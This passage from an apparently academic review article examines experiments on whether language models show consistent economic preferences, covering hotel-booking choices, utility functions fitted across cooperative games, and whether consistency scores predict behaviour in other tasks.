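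Telling the model about the user changed the values far more. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose to 92,562 dollars a night. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since it is about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. It is so high because price had almost no influence on Gemini's choices, which is sensible if the user isn't paying. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room, even when a refundable booking was only slightly more expensive. In both cases the model was following its instructions, so its choices are better evidence of how it interpreted the user than of any preferences of its own.

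Reusens and colleagues also tried several smaller models but excluded them because their choices made so little sense. These models tended to pick the first hotel room listed, regardless of its features, and sometimes appeared to prefer higher prices. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had averaged at least 0.95 in Wang and colleagues' standard budget tasks, so a good score on those tasks evidently did not guarantee sensible choices between rooms.

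### From one game to another

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, asked whether a single set of preferences could explain a model's behaviour in several tasks. They gave 15 standard or newly designed preference tests and three games to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In one game, players contributed to a shared fund; in another, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a collective loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

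Every outcome had a payoff $X$ for the model, a payoff $Y$ for its partner and an effect $E$ on the environment. Apart from a scaling factor, the utility function was

$$U = \theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E .$$

The weights $\theta$ measure how strongly the model's choices depend on money, its partner's share of that money, equality and the environment. For the games, Abels and colleagues also estimated the frequency of behaviours such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. Without these extra parameters, bad planning might be mistaken for selfishness.

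Preferences estimated from the 15 tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but models fitted to one game did help to predict play in the others. All the games lasted up to five rounds, with a choice from 0 to 10 in each round, and the prompt disclosed the partner's strategy. People's scores were likewise related across similar experimental tasks, but not between the experiment and the supermarket.

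The success across games has two possible explanations besides stable preferences. The fitted models include habits such as repeating the last move, which could carry over even if preferences did not. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 24 profiles describing what to value, such as only the environment. A model that followed the same profile in two games would show similar preferences in both because the prompt had supplied them. They also collected results for models without a profile, which are therefore the better test of whether models have preferences of their own. The profiles also make the failure of the preference tests more surprising, since the models had the same profiles there as in the games.

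### A narrow skill or a guide to behaviour

These experiments bear on a disagreement about what a high consistency score shows. It may show only that a model can handle one kind of question, perhaps by applying a simple rule, or it may be evidence of a utility function that also guides the model's behaviour in other tasks.

There is little evidence that a model's budget score predicts its behaviour in other tasks, and some evidence that it does not. GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on budget choices involving money but no better than chance on Seror's moral questions, and two small models with good budget scores could not choose sensibly between hotel rooms. These comparisons are rough because they combine different experiments with different prompts.

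The evidence for the broad reading comes from fitted preferences, which are more informative than scores because they predict particular choices. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted new choices between outcomes, Yamin and colleagues' costs partly predicted the effect of instructions, and Abels and colleagues' models transferred between games. In each case the new task closely resembled the old one. Preferences predicted behaviour much less well when the task changed from choosing an outcome to writing an essay, or from a preference test to a game. The evidence so far suggests a position between the two readings, that preferences extend to similar tasks but not to a model's behaviour in general.

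Tan and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection, that rational-choice models are the wrong framework for language models because generating text does not require comparing outcomes by their value. Seror accepts part of this point, noting that consistent moral answers may only mimic the moral discourse in the training text.

Economists usually reply that passing GARP shows only that the chooser behaved "as if" it were maximising some utility function, whatever actually produced the choices. The same is true when people take the test. The supermarket study cites evidence that people whose choices pass often follow simple rules that only resemble utility maximisation. Yamin and colleagues likewise say that their method describes only what models do, not the mechanism behind it.

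Researchers can soundly reply to Tan and colleagues that the utility function is only a description, but this reply limits what a score can show. An "as if" claim applies to the choices in the data, and the utility functions that fit those choices can predict different next choices. So a researcher who gives this reply can't then use the same score to argue that the model has a goal it will pursue in other tasks. To support that argument, the researcher would have to correctly predict the model's behaviour in a different task.

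Researchers could test such predictions with existing methods. For example, they could fit a utility function to a model's choices in the risk task and use it to predict which of two investment funds the model would recommend to a client who had stated no preferences. The prediction should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as always recommending the fund with the higher average return, and more accurate than a prediction from another model's utility function. If the other model's function predicted the recommendations just as well, the result would show only that language models tend to give similar advice.
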